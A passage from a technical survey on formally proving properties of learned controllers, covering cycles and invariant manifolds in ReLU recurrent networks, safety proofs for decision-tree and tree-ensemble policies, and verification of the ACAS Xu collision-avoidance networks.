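where A and W are weight matrices, h is a constant vector and ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every positive coordinate of z and a 0 for the others. Then ReLU(z) = Dz, and the step is z → (A + WD)z + h. There are 2ⁿ possible matrices D, one for each combination of signs.

Now take a cycle z₁, …, z_k and write B_i for the matrix A + WD in the region of z_i. Then z₂ = B₁z₁ + h, and so on until z₁ = B_k z_k + h. Substituting each equation into the next gives

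z₁ = (I − B_k⋯B₁)⁻¹ (I + B_k + B_kB_{k−1} + … + B_k⋯B₂) h,

if the inverse exists. (The published formula leaves out the term B_k.) The remaining states follow by applying the step. The result is a true cycle only if every state lies in the region assumed for it. Otherwise Eisenmann and colleagues call the cycle virtual.

As an example, take weights from their appendix and h = (1, 0). The network has two coordinates, x and y, and one ReLU, which acts on x:

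- if x ≤ 0, the next state is (0.253x + 0.8y + 1, −0.4x + 0.2y)
- if x ≥ 0, the next state is (−2.83x + 0.8y + 1, 0.5x + 0.2y)

For a cycle that alternates between right and left, the formula gives (1.178, 0.822) and (−1.678, 0.754). The signs of x are as assumed, so the cycle is real. The sequence right, left, left gives (7.835, 1.948), (−19.615, 4.307) and (−0.517, 8.708). The signs again match, so this cycle is real too. Both cycles are stable because the eigenvalues of B_k⋯B₁ are below 1 in absolute value for each. The network settles into one or the other depending on its starting state.

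These numbers are rounded, but the contraction test from the pendulum section easily proves that exact cycles exist near them. As in the one-kink example there, Z₀ and Z₂ are both 0 in any ball that avoids the border. A ball around the rounded two-state cycle avoids the border if its radius is below 1.178. Y is less than 0.0005, so exactly one two-state cycle lies within 0.0005 of the rounded one.

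Some networks are simple enough to analyze by hand. Monfared and Durstewitz (2019), in *Existence of n-cycles and border-collision bifurcations in piecewise-linear continuous maps*, consider networks in which x influences the other coordinates but they don't influence x. Then x follows a map with one kink, whose slope is a on the left and d on the right. If the constant added to x is positive, a cycle that visits right, left, left exists when a > 0 and d < −(1 + a)/a, apart from special cases in the other coordinates. With a = 0.253, d would have to be below −4.95, so the three-state cycle above depends on the influence of y on x.

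With a = 0.5, d = −4 and a constant of 1, the cycle is 0.875, −2.5, −0.25. Monfared and Durstewitz recall a theorem that a continuous map of an interval with a cycle of three states is chaotic, so this cycle proves chaos in x. The theorem doesn't extend to two dimensions, where a rotation by 120 degrees puts every point except the centre on a cycle of three states but isn't chaotic.

### Searching without trying every sequence

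In general nobody knows the order of the regions in advance, and there are about 2^{nk} possible sequences for a cycle of k states. SCYFI, the search algorithm of Eisenmann and colleagues, starts with a random sequence of regions and solves for the cycle. If some coordinates have the wrong sign, it changes the corresponding entries of D to match and solves again. After a set number of failures, it starts from a new random sequence.

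Suppose the network in the example has a fixed point with x ≤ 0. Solving the fixed-point equation with the formula for that region gives (0.872, −0.436), where x is positive, so the assumption was wrong. The formula for x ≥ 0 gives (0.300, 0.188), where x is positive as required, so this is a fixed point of the network.

In tests on networks with two coordinates, the number of sequences the program tried before finding a cycle grew roughly linearly with the cycle's length, although the number of possible sequences quadruples with each additional state. The program also found a stable cycle of 39 states in a network with 6 coordinates and 20 hidden ReLUs, trained on recordings of a nerve cell. The cycle corresponds to the cell's regular spikes. The network's 20 ReLUs divide six-dimensional space into at most 60,460 regions, but there are still more than 10¹⁸⁰ possible sequences of 39 regions.

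Eisenmann and colleagues prove that enough random restarts almost surely succeed, but they have stronger bounds on the search time only for restricted weights. A search that finds no cycle therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) covers all states at once. It models the plant and controller as ReLU recurrent networks and combines them into one network. It represents the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state t steps later, using a binary variable for each ReLU that could be on or off. From this set it computes the states that the loop can reach and the starting states that lead to a given target.

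Zhang and Xu do not look for cycles, but one could in principle do so by requiring the two states in a pair to be equal, including the network's memory. If no pair met this condition, no cycle of that length would exist in the region. However, the number of binary variables grows with every step, and the result would apply to the network that approximates the plant, not necessarily to the plant itself.

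### Following manifolds across borders

A saddle is a fixed point or cycle that attracts nearby states in some directions and repels them in others. Its stable manifold is the set of states that converge to it, and its unstable manifold is the set of states that converge to it when time runs backwards. Stable manifolds often form the boundary between starting states with different outcomes. For a pendulum, such a boundary could separate the states that lead it to settle upright from those that lead it to keep rotating.

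*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) computes these manifolds region by region. It uses SCYFI to find saddles. Near a saddle, the stable and unstable manifolds are flat, and the eigenvectors of the local matrix give their directions. The program samples points on this flat piece and moves them into neighbouring regions, forwards for the unstable manifold and backwards for the stable one. It then fits a new piece to the points in each region and repeats.

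To step backwards, the program must solve z_t = (A + WD)z_{t−1} + h for z_{t−1} without knowing which region z_{t−1} is in. It first assumes the region of z_t and checks the answer with a forward step. If the check fails, it tries the region that contains the answer it got, and then other regions.

This method assumes that every state has exactly one predecessor. The two-coordinate network above violates this assumption because the determinants of its matrices, 0.37 and −0.97, have opposite signs, which makes the network fold the plane along the border. Eisenmann and colleagues therefore penalise negative determinants during training. Checking 1 per cent of the regions was enough to make nearly all determinants positive.

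They state that a network is invertible if its determinants all have the same sign. This is true if each ReLU acts on a single coordinate, but it can fail for networks with a hidden layer. The function (|x| − |y|, |x + y| − |x − y|) can be written as such a network because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its determinant is 2 in every region, but it sends (x, y) and (−x, −y) to the same state.

The fitting step is also approximate. Affine maps send straight segments to straight segments, so the manifolds consist of flat pieces. Where the network's state moves in a spiral, many short pieces can look like a curve, and the program fits a smooth surface to them.

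### From a crossing to chaos

A homoclinic point is a point, other than the saddle itself, where the stable and unstable manifolds of one saddle cross. Its trajectory converges to the saddle both forwards and backwards in time. By the Smale–Birkhoff theorem, a crossing at a non-zero angle implies chaos, with infinitely many cycles nearby.

One of the networks of Eisenmann and colleagues is small enough to check by hand:

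- if x ≤ 0, the next state is (−1.77x + 0.6y − 0.7, −0.9x + 0.15y − 0.4)
- if x ≥ 0, the next state is (1.5x + 0.6y − 0.7, −0.75x + 0.15y − 0.4)

The map has a saddle at (−0.288, −0.165) with eigenvalues −0.192 and −1.428. The unstable manifold starts as a straight segment through the saddle, from (−0.700, −0.400) to (0.300, 0.170). The second formula applies where x > 0, and it maps that part of the segment to a new segment from (−0.700, −0.400) to (−0.148, −0.599).

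The stable manifold near the saddle is a line of slope 2.63. One end of the new segment is 0.85 above this line and the other is 0.80 below it, so the segment crosses the line, at (−0.417, −0.502). Going forwards from there, x is −0.264, −0.293 and so on, approaching the saddle. Going backwards, x is 0.154, −0.598, −0.071 and so on, also approaching the saddle. No state of this trajectory is on the border, so the theorem for smooth maps applies around it. The margins are far larger than any rounding error, and interval arithmetic would make the calculation a complete proof.

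Eisenmann and colleagues give a similar sign test for networks with two coordinates, but it needs a correction. The test starts at the point where the unstable line meets the border and compares the next two states. In this network, those states are (−0.700, −0.400) and (0.300, 0.170), which lie on the unstable line on opposite sides of the saddle, so the test finds only the saddle. This happens whenever the unstable eigenvalue is negative, and finding a real crossing then takes a third step.

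### How accurate the computed manifolds are

The larger experiments use ordinary floating-point arithmetic without error bounds. To measure accuracy, Eisenmann and colleagues start trajectories on a computed manifold and record how close each one gets to the saddle. The error is the smallest squared distance reached divided by the squared distance at the start, and it should be 0 for points on the manifold. They then compute the fraction of random points that have a larger error than every sampled point on the manifold. The score is this fraction minus the median error on the manifold, and a perfect score is 1.

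| System | Network | Median error on manifold | Random points with larger error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test map | 2 coordinates, 1 ReLU | 0.0000016 | 98% | 0.98 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 coordinates, 10 ReLUs | 0.0066 | 97% | 0.97 |
| Choice between two options | 15 coordinates, 6 ReLUs | 0.00011 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system | 3 coordinates, 20 ReLUs | 0.12 | 90% | 0.78 |
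| Nerve cell recording | 25 coordinates, 6 ReLUs | 0.0000000065 | 76% | 0.76 |

For the Lorenz system, an error of 0.12 means a typical trajectory covers only about two thirds of the distance to the saddle. Some of this shortfall may come from the test, because rounding errors grow along the unstable directions. In the nerve-cell network, the manifold separates a resting state from a spiking cycle of 38 states. The resting state is about 1.2 from this boundary and the cycle is about 2.3 from it at its lowest point, so starting the spiking takes a smaller disturbance than stopping it.

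The claim of chaos is weakest for a network with 80 coordinates and 4 ReLUs, trained on a human electrocardiogram. The program found a point where the unstable manifold of one saddle meets the stable manifold of another, to within about 10⁻¹⁰. A connection in one direction isn't enough to confirm chaos, although Eisenmann and colleagues write that this one does. For example, if three independent coordinates follow x → min(2x, (x + 1)/2), y → 2y and w → w/2, trajectories lead from the saddle (0, 0, 0) to the saddle (1, 0, 0) and the manifolds cross at an angle, but the system isn't chaotic. The network's largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, is about 0.0074. This positive value suggests weak chaos, but it too is a numerical estimate.

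A proof for a large network would have to enclose the saddle and its eigenvectors in intervals and follow the exact flat pieces of the manifolds instead of fitted ones. It would also have to show that the manifolds cross, since two surfaces can come within 10⁻¹⁰ of each other without meeting. It would need only the pieces that lead from the saddle to the crossing, which also helps when the manifolds fold into fractals that the fitting method can't represent.

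### Why Hopf proofs need smooth networks

For smooth recurrent networks, researchers have already proved that cycles exist in hundreds of dimensions. Kuehn and Queirolo (2022), in *Computer Validation of Neural Network Dynamics*, treat a network as the differential equation

x′ = tanh((S + γI + P)x).

S is a random antisymmetric matrix, P is a small random perturbation and γ is an adjustable number. The origin is an equilibrium, and its stability depends on the eigenvalues of S + γI + P. The eigenvalues of S are purely imaginary, and P shifts them slightly. As γ increases, the eigenvalues of the sum cross the imaginary axis pair by pair. Under mild conditions, each crossing is a Hopf bifurcation, which creates a small periodic orbit around the equilibrium.

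Kuehn and Queirolo solve for the equilibrium, γ, the imaginary eigenvalue and its eigenvector together. For 400 neurons this gives 1,202 unknowns. Their contraction test, done in interval arithmetic, succeeds for 198 of the 200 bifurcations they had found numerically. They prove several hundred bifurcations across all their networks.

They also compute the first Lyapunov coefficient, which determines whether the new orbit is stable. It was positive in every case for these networks, so the orbits are unstable. A non-zero coefficient is a separate condition from the eigenvalues crossing the axis at non-zero speed, although they describe the two as equivalent. The eigenvalues do cross at non-zero speed here, because adding γI moves every eigenvalue to the right at speed 1.

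The weights are random, so the theorems don't concern trained networks. They also guarantee periodic orbits only when γ is close enough to each bifurcation, and they don't specify how close. Kuehn and Queirolo follow some orbits further with standard software, but not rigorously.

The proof depends on the network's second and third derivatives. The equation for the eigenvector contains the first derivative, so Newton's method needs the second, and the bound over the ball uses the third. The Lyapunov coefficient also combines second and third derivatives. For a ReLU network, the second and third derivatives are zero inside every linear region and don't exist at the kinks.

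ReLU networks behave differently, so this is more than a technical obstacle. When a pair of complex eigenvalues reaches the stability limit inside a region, the fixed point becomes a centre surrounded by a family of closed curves (Eisenmann et al., 2023). Beyond the limit, states spiral outward, and only reaching a kink can stop their growth.

Two equations for the distance r from the equilibrium show the difference. In the smooth equation r′ = γr − r³, the periodic orbit has radius √γ, which grows from zero as γ increases from zero. In the equation r′ = γr − ReLU(r − 1), every positive radius up to 1 gives a periodic orbit when γ = 0, but only the radius 1/(1 − γ) does when γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.01, the orbit has radius 0.1 in the smooth equation and about 1.01 in the ReLU equation. The ReLU orbit is beyond the kink at r = 1, so it can't be found from derivatives at the equilibrium.

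## Decision-tree controllers: splitting at every threshold

A decision tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold until it reaches a leaf, which holds an action. Between thresholds the action is constant, so the contraction test can apply. At a threshold the action jumps and there is no generalised Jacobian, so proofs split the set of states there instead.

### One threshold and two plants

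A tree with a single threshold returns u = −1 if x is above 0 and u = 1 otherwise. If it controls the damped plant x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + 0.2u_t, a cycle between a positive state a and −a must satisfy 0.9a − 0.2 = −a, so a = 0.2/1.9, or about 0.105. Both states are well away from the threshold, and the loop has slope 0.9 at each. With the guess (0.105, −0.105), the contraction test proves that exactly one such cycle lies within 0.0003 of the guess. The cycle is stable because two steps multiply a small deviation by 0.81, which is below 1.

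Without damping, the plant is x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.2u_t. A state between 0 and 0.2 moves down by 0.2 and then back up, so every state in (−0.2, 0.2] lies on a cycle. The two-step slope is 1 and no cycle is isolated, so the test must fail, as it does for the water tank with its decision-tree controller.

We can still prove that the undamped loop never leaves [−0.2, 0.2] by splitting the interval at 0. The left half moves to [−0.2, 0] + 0.2 = [0, 0.2] and the right half to [0, 0.2] − 0.2 = [−0.2, 0], so the next state is always in the original interval. Both halves include the threshold, so the proof holds whichever action the tree takes there. Without the split, interval arithmetic allows any action from −1 to 1 and gives [−0.4, 0.4] for the next state, which is too wide to prove the result.

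This proof has no margin for rounding error. A computer can't store 0.2 exactly in binary, and rounding outward would push the result slightly outside the interval. Starting from [−0.25, 0.25] leaves a margin of 0.05, because the halves then move to [−0.05, 0.2] and [−0.2, 0.05].

For the damped plant, splitting proves the stronger result that every trajectory starting in [−0.2, 0.2] converges to the cycle. The left half of this interval moves to [0.02, 0.2] and the right half to [−0.2, −0.02]. After one step, every state is therefore at least 0.02 from the threshold, and it then alternates between these two intervals. Each step multiplies the distance between two states in the same interval by 0.9, so the distance from any trajectory to the cycle shrinks to zero.

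### VIPER: a perfect score and a counterexample

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm that trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network. VIPER repeatedly runs the current tree, labels each state the tree reaches with the action the network would take, and fits a new tree to all the data so far. It gives more weight to states where a wrong action would do more harm, which keeps the trees small. On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score, while imitation without the weights needed 7,967.

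Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so they proved a theorem about a toy version with one paddle, at the bottom of the screen. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so it crosses the field twice in at most 40 steps. They proved that a ball starting in the upper half returns there within 40 steps, which implies by induction that the paddle never misses.

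The ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree's action is constant between thresholds, so each piece of the state space has its own linear formula. Bastani and colleagues wrote the negation of the claim as a combination of linear inequalities and gave it to Z3, a program that checks whether such a combination has a solution. Z3 treats every piece exactly, so the thresholds cause no loss of precision.

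Z3 found a solution, which corresponds to a game the controller loses. The 31-node tree had a perfect score in 50 test games, but when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Adding a node at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in such cases fixed the problem, and so did making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses, but neither proof covers the unmodified tree playing the unmodified game. The original network did not have this failure, but it may have others.

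The results for a cart and pole are more limited. Bastani and colleagues proved that a tree keeps the pole up for ten steps, which is 0.2 seconds at the usual 50 actions per second. Their proof also uses a linear approximation of the equations of motion and doesn't bound the error.

They then tried to prove stability, meaning that the cart and pole converge to rest with the pole upright. Their first tree could only push left or right at full force and could not hold the pole still, so they trained another tree with a linear formula at each leaf. They looked for a Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases along every trajectory towards the target. The calculation took 3.9 seconds and gave a stable region containing all states within 0.03 of the target in every variable.

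This proof avoids the thresholds by using only the formula of the leaf that contains the target. It also replaces the equations of motion with a degree-5 polynomial. The argument has a gap. Bastani and colleagues take the stable region for that leaf's formula and keep the part inside the leaf, but a trajectory that starts there may cross a threshold on its way to the target, after which another formula applies. One could close the gap by shrinking the region to a level set of the Lyapunov function that lies entirely inside the leaf, because trajectories cannot leave such a set.

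### Following sets of states in continuous time

A check at separate steps can also miss a failure between them. A quadrotor, for example, could leave its safety corridor and return before the next check. Schilling, Lukina and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented the first algorithm that covers the time in between. The controller again holds its action between readings, and for each of these periods the algorithm does the following:

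1. It sends the current set of states down the tree. If the whole set is on one side of a threshold, it follows that branch. Otherwise it cuts the set in two and follows both.
2. For each piece, it solves the plant's differential equation with the leaf's action held constant. This gives one enclosure of all states during the period and another of the states at its end.
3. It adds the states during the period to the reachable set, which must not touch the unsafe states, and starts the next period from the end states.

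The second step uses Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial over a given domain, plus an interval that bounds the error. For example, the polynomial x² − x + 1 on [−1, 1] with an error between −0.5 and 0.5 describes the numbers from 0.25 to 3.5. For the plant, the polynomial depends on time and on the starting state, so it preserves relationships between the state variables that a box would lose. This reduces the wrapping effect. The tree's jumps don't interfere because the action is constant during each period.

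Cutting a curved set along a threshold is hard, so the program puts a box around the set and cuts the box. Schilling and colleagues identify this approximation as the main source of error. Splitting can also take a lot of computation, because a tree with ℓ leaves can turn one set into ℓ sets in each period, or ℓ^k after k periods. No cut is necessary when all the leaves that a set reaches have the same action.

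To prove that a property holds for unlimited time, the program looks for a fixpoint, where every set at the start of a period lies inside the sets from earlier periods, so no new states can appear. The program checks this only after a cut, when the sets are boxes, because testing whether one Taylor model contains another is difficult.

The table gives the results. Schilling and colleagues report two run times for each tree, one in their text and one in their table of averages over ten runs. The two times differ considerably for three of the systems.

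| System | Nodes in tree | Depth | Time (averages) | Time (text) | What the proof establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | 10 | 84 s | 6.5 min | stays in its corridor and reaches the end |
| Cart and pole | 5 | 2 | 15 s | 40 s | pole stays up forever |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 7 | 2 | 101 s | 100 s | free end reaches the target height |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | 3 | 113 s | 112 s | free end reaches the target height |
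| Mountain car | 9 | 3 | 7 s | 16 s | car reaches the top within 132 steps |

The tree for the cart and pole pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and right otherwise. The proof shows that the angle never exceeds 0.06 radians, about 3.4 degrees. (The main text gives the limit as 0.06 degrees, but this must be a misprint, since the starting angles go up to 0.05 radians.) The fixpoint covers only the angle and angular velocity, so the proof does not show that the cart stays on its track. These two variables are enough to bound the pole's angle because neither the tree nor the pole's equation of motion uses the cart's position or velocity.

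Some of the starting sets are small. For the acrobot, the larger part of the set lets each of the two starting angles vary by only 0.001 radians. Good simulations don't guarantee a successful proof, because errors build up with every cut. Schilling and colleagues tried and failed to verify a cart and pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

They also tried a general tool for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. For the cart and pole, it completed four of 25 periods in 22 seconds, then got stuck at the first cut. Their algorithm is faster because it follows only the branches that the current set can take. In their experience, the difficulty depends mainly on how often the reachable sets straddle a threshold, and less on the tree's size.

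### Why no algorithm works for every tree

Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can determine for every tree whether the loop eventually reaches a given goal. This is true even when the plant just adds the action to the state at every step, because a tree can then simulate a counter machine, a basic model of a computer with two counters and a numbered list of instructions.

The state has three variables, one for each counter and one for the number of the current instruction. The upper part of the tree uses thresholds on the instruction number to find the branch for the current instruction. If the instruction is to add 1 to the first counter, the leaf returns the action (1, 0, 1), which raises that counter and moves on to the next instruction. If instruction 3 is "go to instruction 7 if the first counter is zero", the tree returns (0, 0, 4) when that counter is at most 0 and (0,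 0, 1) otherwise. The instruction to stop sets the instruction number to 0.

The loop therefore reaches instruction number 0 exactly when the machine stops, and no algorithm can determine for every counter machine whether this happens. Particular trees can still have proofs that cover unlimited time, as in the cart-and-pole example. The construction also needs counters that can grow without limit.

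With a limit on the number of steps, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can answer it using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, and that the question is at least as hard as every other problem solvable in polynomial memory. Polynomial memory is enough because an algorithm can guess a starting state and follow its trajectory, storing only the current state and a step counter. Savitch's theorem shows that an algorithm can do without the guessing and still use polynomial memory.

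Schilling and colleagues prove that the problem is this hard by making a tree simulate a Turing machine that can use only the part of the tape containing its input. Each tape cell has its own state variable, and two more variables hold the machine's internal state and the position of its head. The tree looks up the internal state, then the head position, then the symbol in that cell, and the leaf it reaches makes the required changes. Their example has 3 internal states, 3 positions and 4 symbols, which gives 36 leaves. In their general estimate of the tree's size, they add these quantities when they should multiply them, but the product is still polynomial, so the proof holds.

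The hardness depends on letting the number of state variables grow and the step limit become exponentially large, so it implies little about a cart and pole with four variables and 200 steps. The practical obstacle there is the number of pieces.

### Longer proofs and rare failures

In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) extended the proofs for the cart and pole far beyond ten steps. Their program splits boxes at the thresholds and uses interval arithmetic to bound where each piece goes next. To save memory, it drops a box if another box with the same action contains it.

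Six trees with nearly perfect average returns were all proved safe for ten steps, the limit in VIPER's proof. None could be proved safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof reached only 27. A failed proof may be due to overestimation, but two of the trees do fail. One of them failed from just 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test with 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss the problem.

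The interval calculation is accurate, and in a typical step it widens a box by at most 0.02 per cent in each direction. But the widened box may extend slightly past a threshold, and the part on the other side then becomes a new box with a different action. These extra boxes multiply until the program runs out of memory.

For a car that has to gain speed to climb out of a valley, the program used zonotopes, which are symmetric, flat-sided shapes that can tilt and stretch with the plant's motion. A linear map turns a zonotope exactly into another zonotope, whereas the image of a box usually has to be enclosed in a larger box. Boxes are easier to split at a threshold because the pieces are still boxes, while the pieces of a zonotope are usually not zonotopes and need new enclosures.

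When a proof fails, VESPA traces the failing sets back to earlier states and retrains the tree, starting about half of the episodes from those states. For the cart and pole, this raised the average number of steps proved safe from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, and no tree was provably safe for all 200 steps. For the car, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every starting position. Earlier proofs had covered 15 to 30 per cent of these positions. Retraining without the failing states succeeded in 46 of 60 runs, so those states helped only moderately.

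### Repairing one cell at a time

Retraining can remove one failure and create another. Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, instead change the controller only where the proof requires it. Their controllers are digital circuits, not trees, but the same splitting works because they also divide the state space into finitely many boxes, or cells, with one action each.

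If a set of states can reach an unsafe state in the next step, the program searches for a different action that prevents this. If no action does, it goes back one step and searches for actions that are safe for two steps, and so on. For example, a car that is going too fast and is too close to the one in front should have braked earlier. Different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver searches for a single choice that satisfies all the requirements.

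The program always terminates. It finds a repair whenever the enclosures and the actions it tries allow one, unless the solver runs out of time. It repaired all five controllers in a cruise-control task and proved that the repaired controllers never hit the car in front. This took about 19 seconds per controller when the program tried only full braking as a repair.

In another task, a controller for a moving car had no failures in 1,000 simulations, but the verifier found a possible failure after three steps. Changing 39 cells was enough for a proof. Some of these changes may have been unnecessary, because the verifier overestimates the set of reachable states.

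### Ensembles of trees

A tree ensemble adds the scores that several trees give each action and picks the action with the highest total. Its action is still constant between thresholds, but each region corresponds to a combination of leaves, one from each tree. Thirty trees of depth 15 can have up to 2^450 such combinations, although many of them contain no states.

Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, group states by which of a set of conditions they satisfy, without listing every region the thresholds create. A solver designed for tree ensembles determines which groups can lead to which. If no path through the groups leads from the start to an unsafe state, the controller is safe. If there is such a path, it may combine steps that no single trajectory takes, so the program divides the groups further and tries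 again.

Schubert and Höller (2026), in *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, represent sets of states exactly, using graphs called decision diagrams. This requires integer state variables, so their method suits tasks such as stacking blocks or delivering packages better than continuous motion. It computes the ensemble's actions only for the states the search has just reached. This version settled 27 of 30 benchmark ensembles, compared with 26 for the method of Jain and colleagues. On one task with six blocks, it took 138 seconds instead of 3,153.

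### Does replacing a network with a tree make proofs easier?

A single decision is usually faster to verify for a decision tree than for a neural network. Bastani and colleagues calculated how far a state in Atari Pong can change before the controller's action changes. This took under 3 seconds per state for their tree. For a neural network, a specialised verifier took between 12 and 649 seconds for each of four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

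The best evidence for whole trajectories comes from Jain and colleagues, who trained tree ensembles to imitate networks on the same tasks. The ensembles usually performed about as well as the networks and were almost always faster to verify, often by orders of magnitude. Some were verified in seconds, while verification of the corresponding network was still unfinished after 12 hours.

The evidence for continuous motion is weaker. An earlier proof about a network for the quadrotor had to divide the starting set into 16 parts, which took 10 to 59 minutes each. Schilling and colleagues verified their tree on the whole set in at most 6.5 minutes, but they used a different program. Trees also have the disadvantage that they can send neighbouring states in different directions, while a continuous network gives nearby states similar actions, which helps to keep a set of states together.

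A proof about a controller that imitates a network does not guarantee anything about the network itself. VIPER's tree for toy Pong had a failure that the network it imitated did not have. In a study by Jain and colleagues, a network could drive a robot into a wall, but the ensembles that imitated the network turned the robot away at the last step.

An exact conversion avoids this problem. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts a ReLU network that chooses from a finite list of actions into a tree that always makes the same choice, so one can verify the tree and keep using the network. The conversion first splits on the sign of each neuron that can be either on or off in the current region. Once all the signs are fixed, each action's score is an affine function, and further splits determine which score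 is highest. The algorithm leaves out branches that no state can reach.

For example, suppose a network scores "left" as ReLU(x − y) and "right" as 1. The tree first checks whether x − y ≤ 0. If so, the scores are 0 and 1, and it chooses "right". If not, it checks whether x − y ≤ 1. It chooses "right" if this is true and "left" otherwise.

These thresholds are diagonal lines, unlike those in the trees above, which compare a single variable with a number. Cutting a box along a diagonal doesn't produce two boxes, so methods that rely on boxes would need new enclosures after each cut. A tree with only single-variable thresholds could only approximate this network, using a staircase in place of the diagonal.

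Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes in the tree grows only polynomially with the width of the network's largest hidden layer. In their tests, verifying the tree was up to 21 times as fast as verifying the network for the mountain car, but only up to twice as fast for the cart and pole. The tree and the network choose the same actions, so the difference in speed comes from how the controller is represented. The tree also switches actions at the same states as the network, so a verifier still has to track the states on both sides of each switch.

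## Aircraft collision-avoidance networks: covering every starting state

Most verifiers work on the network itself instead of turning it into a tree. Their standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft (the intruder) and gives its own aircraft (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right.

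The original system looks up its advice in tables that take more than 2 gigabytes, too much for older avionics. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) describes a replacement that needs about 3 megabytes. It consists of 45 ReLU networks and chooses which one to use based on the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), has six hidden layers of 50 neurons and returns a score for each piece of advice. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

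The scores are continuous with kinks, but the advice jumps wherever two scores tie for lowest. Proofs handle this by allowing either piece of advice at a tie.

### One decision

The narrowest question is whether a network gives the right advice for every input in a box. For example, the requirement might be that it never returns "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A counterexample would be an input in the box for which the clear-of-conflict score is no higher than any of the other four scores. These conditions and the limits of the box are all linear inequalities, and only the ReLUs are nonlinear.

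Case splitting lets a proof handle ReLU neurons without needing a derivative at the kink. If a neuron computes y = ReLU(z), then either z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. These two cases describe the function exactly, and they agree at z = 0, where both apply. Once every neuron has a case, only linear inequalities remain, and a linear programming solver can determine whether they have a solution. A solution is a counterexample to the property being checked. If no combination of cases has a solution, the property holds.

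Three hundred neurons, each either on or off, have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues made the problem manageable with Reluplex, which extends the simplex method for linear programming and considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary. They tested it on ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

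Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for every network. Schilling and Zimmermann note in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* that Sälzer and Lange later fixed some gaps in the proof.

### Bounding first and splitting later

Newer verifiers try to avoid most of the cases. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0. The triangle relaxation replaces y = ReLU(z) with three inequalities:

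y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ).

For inputs in [−1, 2], the last inequality is y ≤ 2(z + 1)/3, and the three inequalities define a triangle with corners (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 2). This is the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the neuron. It is least accurate at the kink, where it allows any y from 0 to 2/3 although the true value is 0.

The errors matter when several neurons contribute to a score. Take

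s = ReLU(z) − 2·ReLU(z − 1)

for z in [−1, 2], and suppose we want to prove that s stays below 1.2. The true maximum is 1, at z = 1. There, however, the triangle allows the first neuron to return 4/3 while the second returns 0, so the relaxation gives only s ≤ 4/3.

Solving a linear program for every bound is slow in a large network. Bound propagation is faster because it keeps only the two lines from the first section, one below each neuron and one above, which lets the program substitute backwards from the output to the input. If the line below the second neuron is α(z − 1), then

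s ≤ 2(z + 1)/3 − 2α(z − 1).

With α = 0 this bound reaches 2. With α = 1/3 the terms in z cancel, and the bound is 4/3 everywhere, as good as the triangle's. The verifier α,β-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent on a graphics processor.

If the bounds are still too loose, branch and bound splits one neuron into two cases and calculates new bounds for each. For z ≤ 0, both neurons output 0, so s = 0. For z ≥ 0, the first neuron outputs exactly z, so s ≤ z − 2α(z − 1), which equals 1 for α = 1/2. Both bounds are below 1.2, so the proof is complete without splitting the second neuron. For networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu, a verifier can also split the input box.

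In the 2026 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), the ACAS Xu networks accounted for 186 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each. Tools had 116 seconds per question. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools, with 3,164 questions answered. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it also won the previous year. Vibecheck came second in 2026 with 3,108 answers. Its developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

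Verifiers sometimes give wrong answers. Ladner and colleagues list 94 answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding errors, discussed in a later section, are one possible cause.

### Twenty seconds of flight

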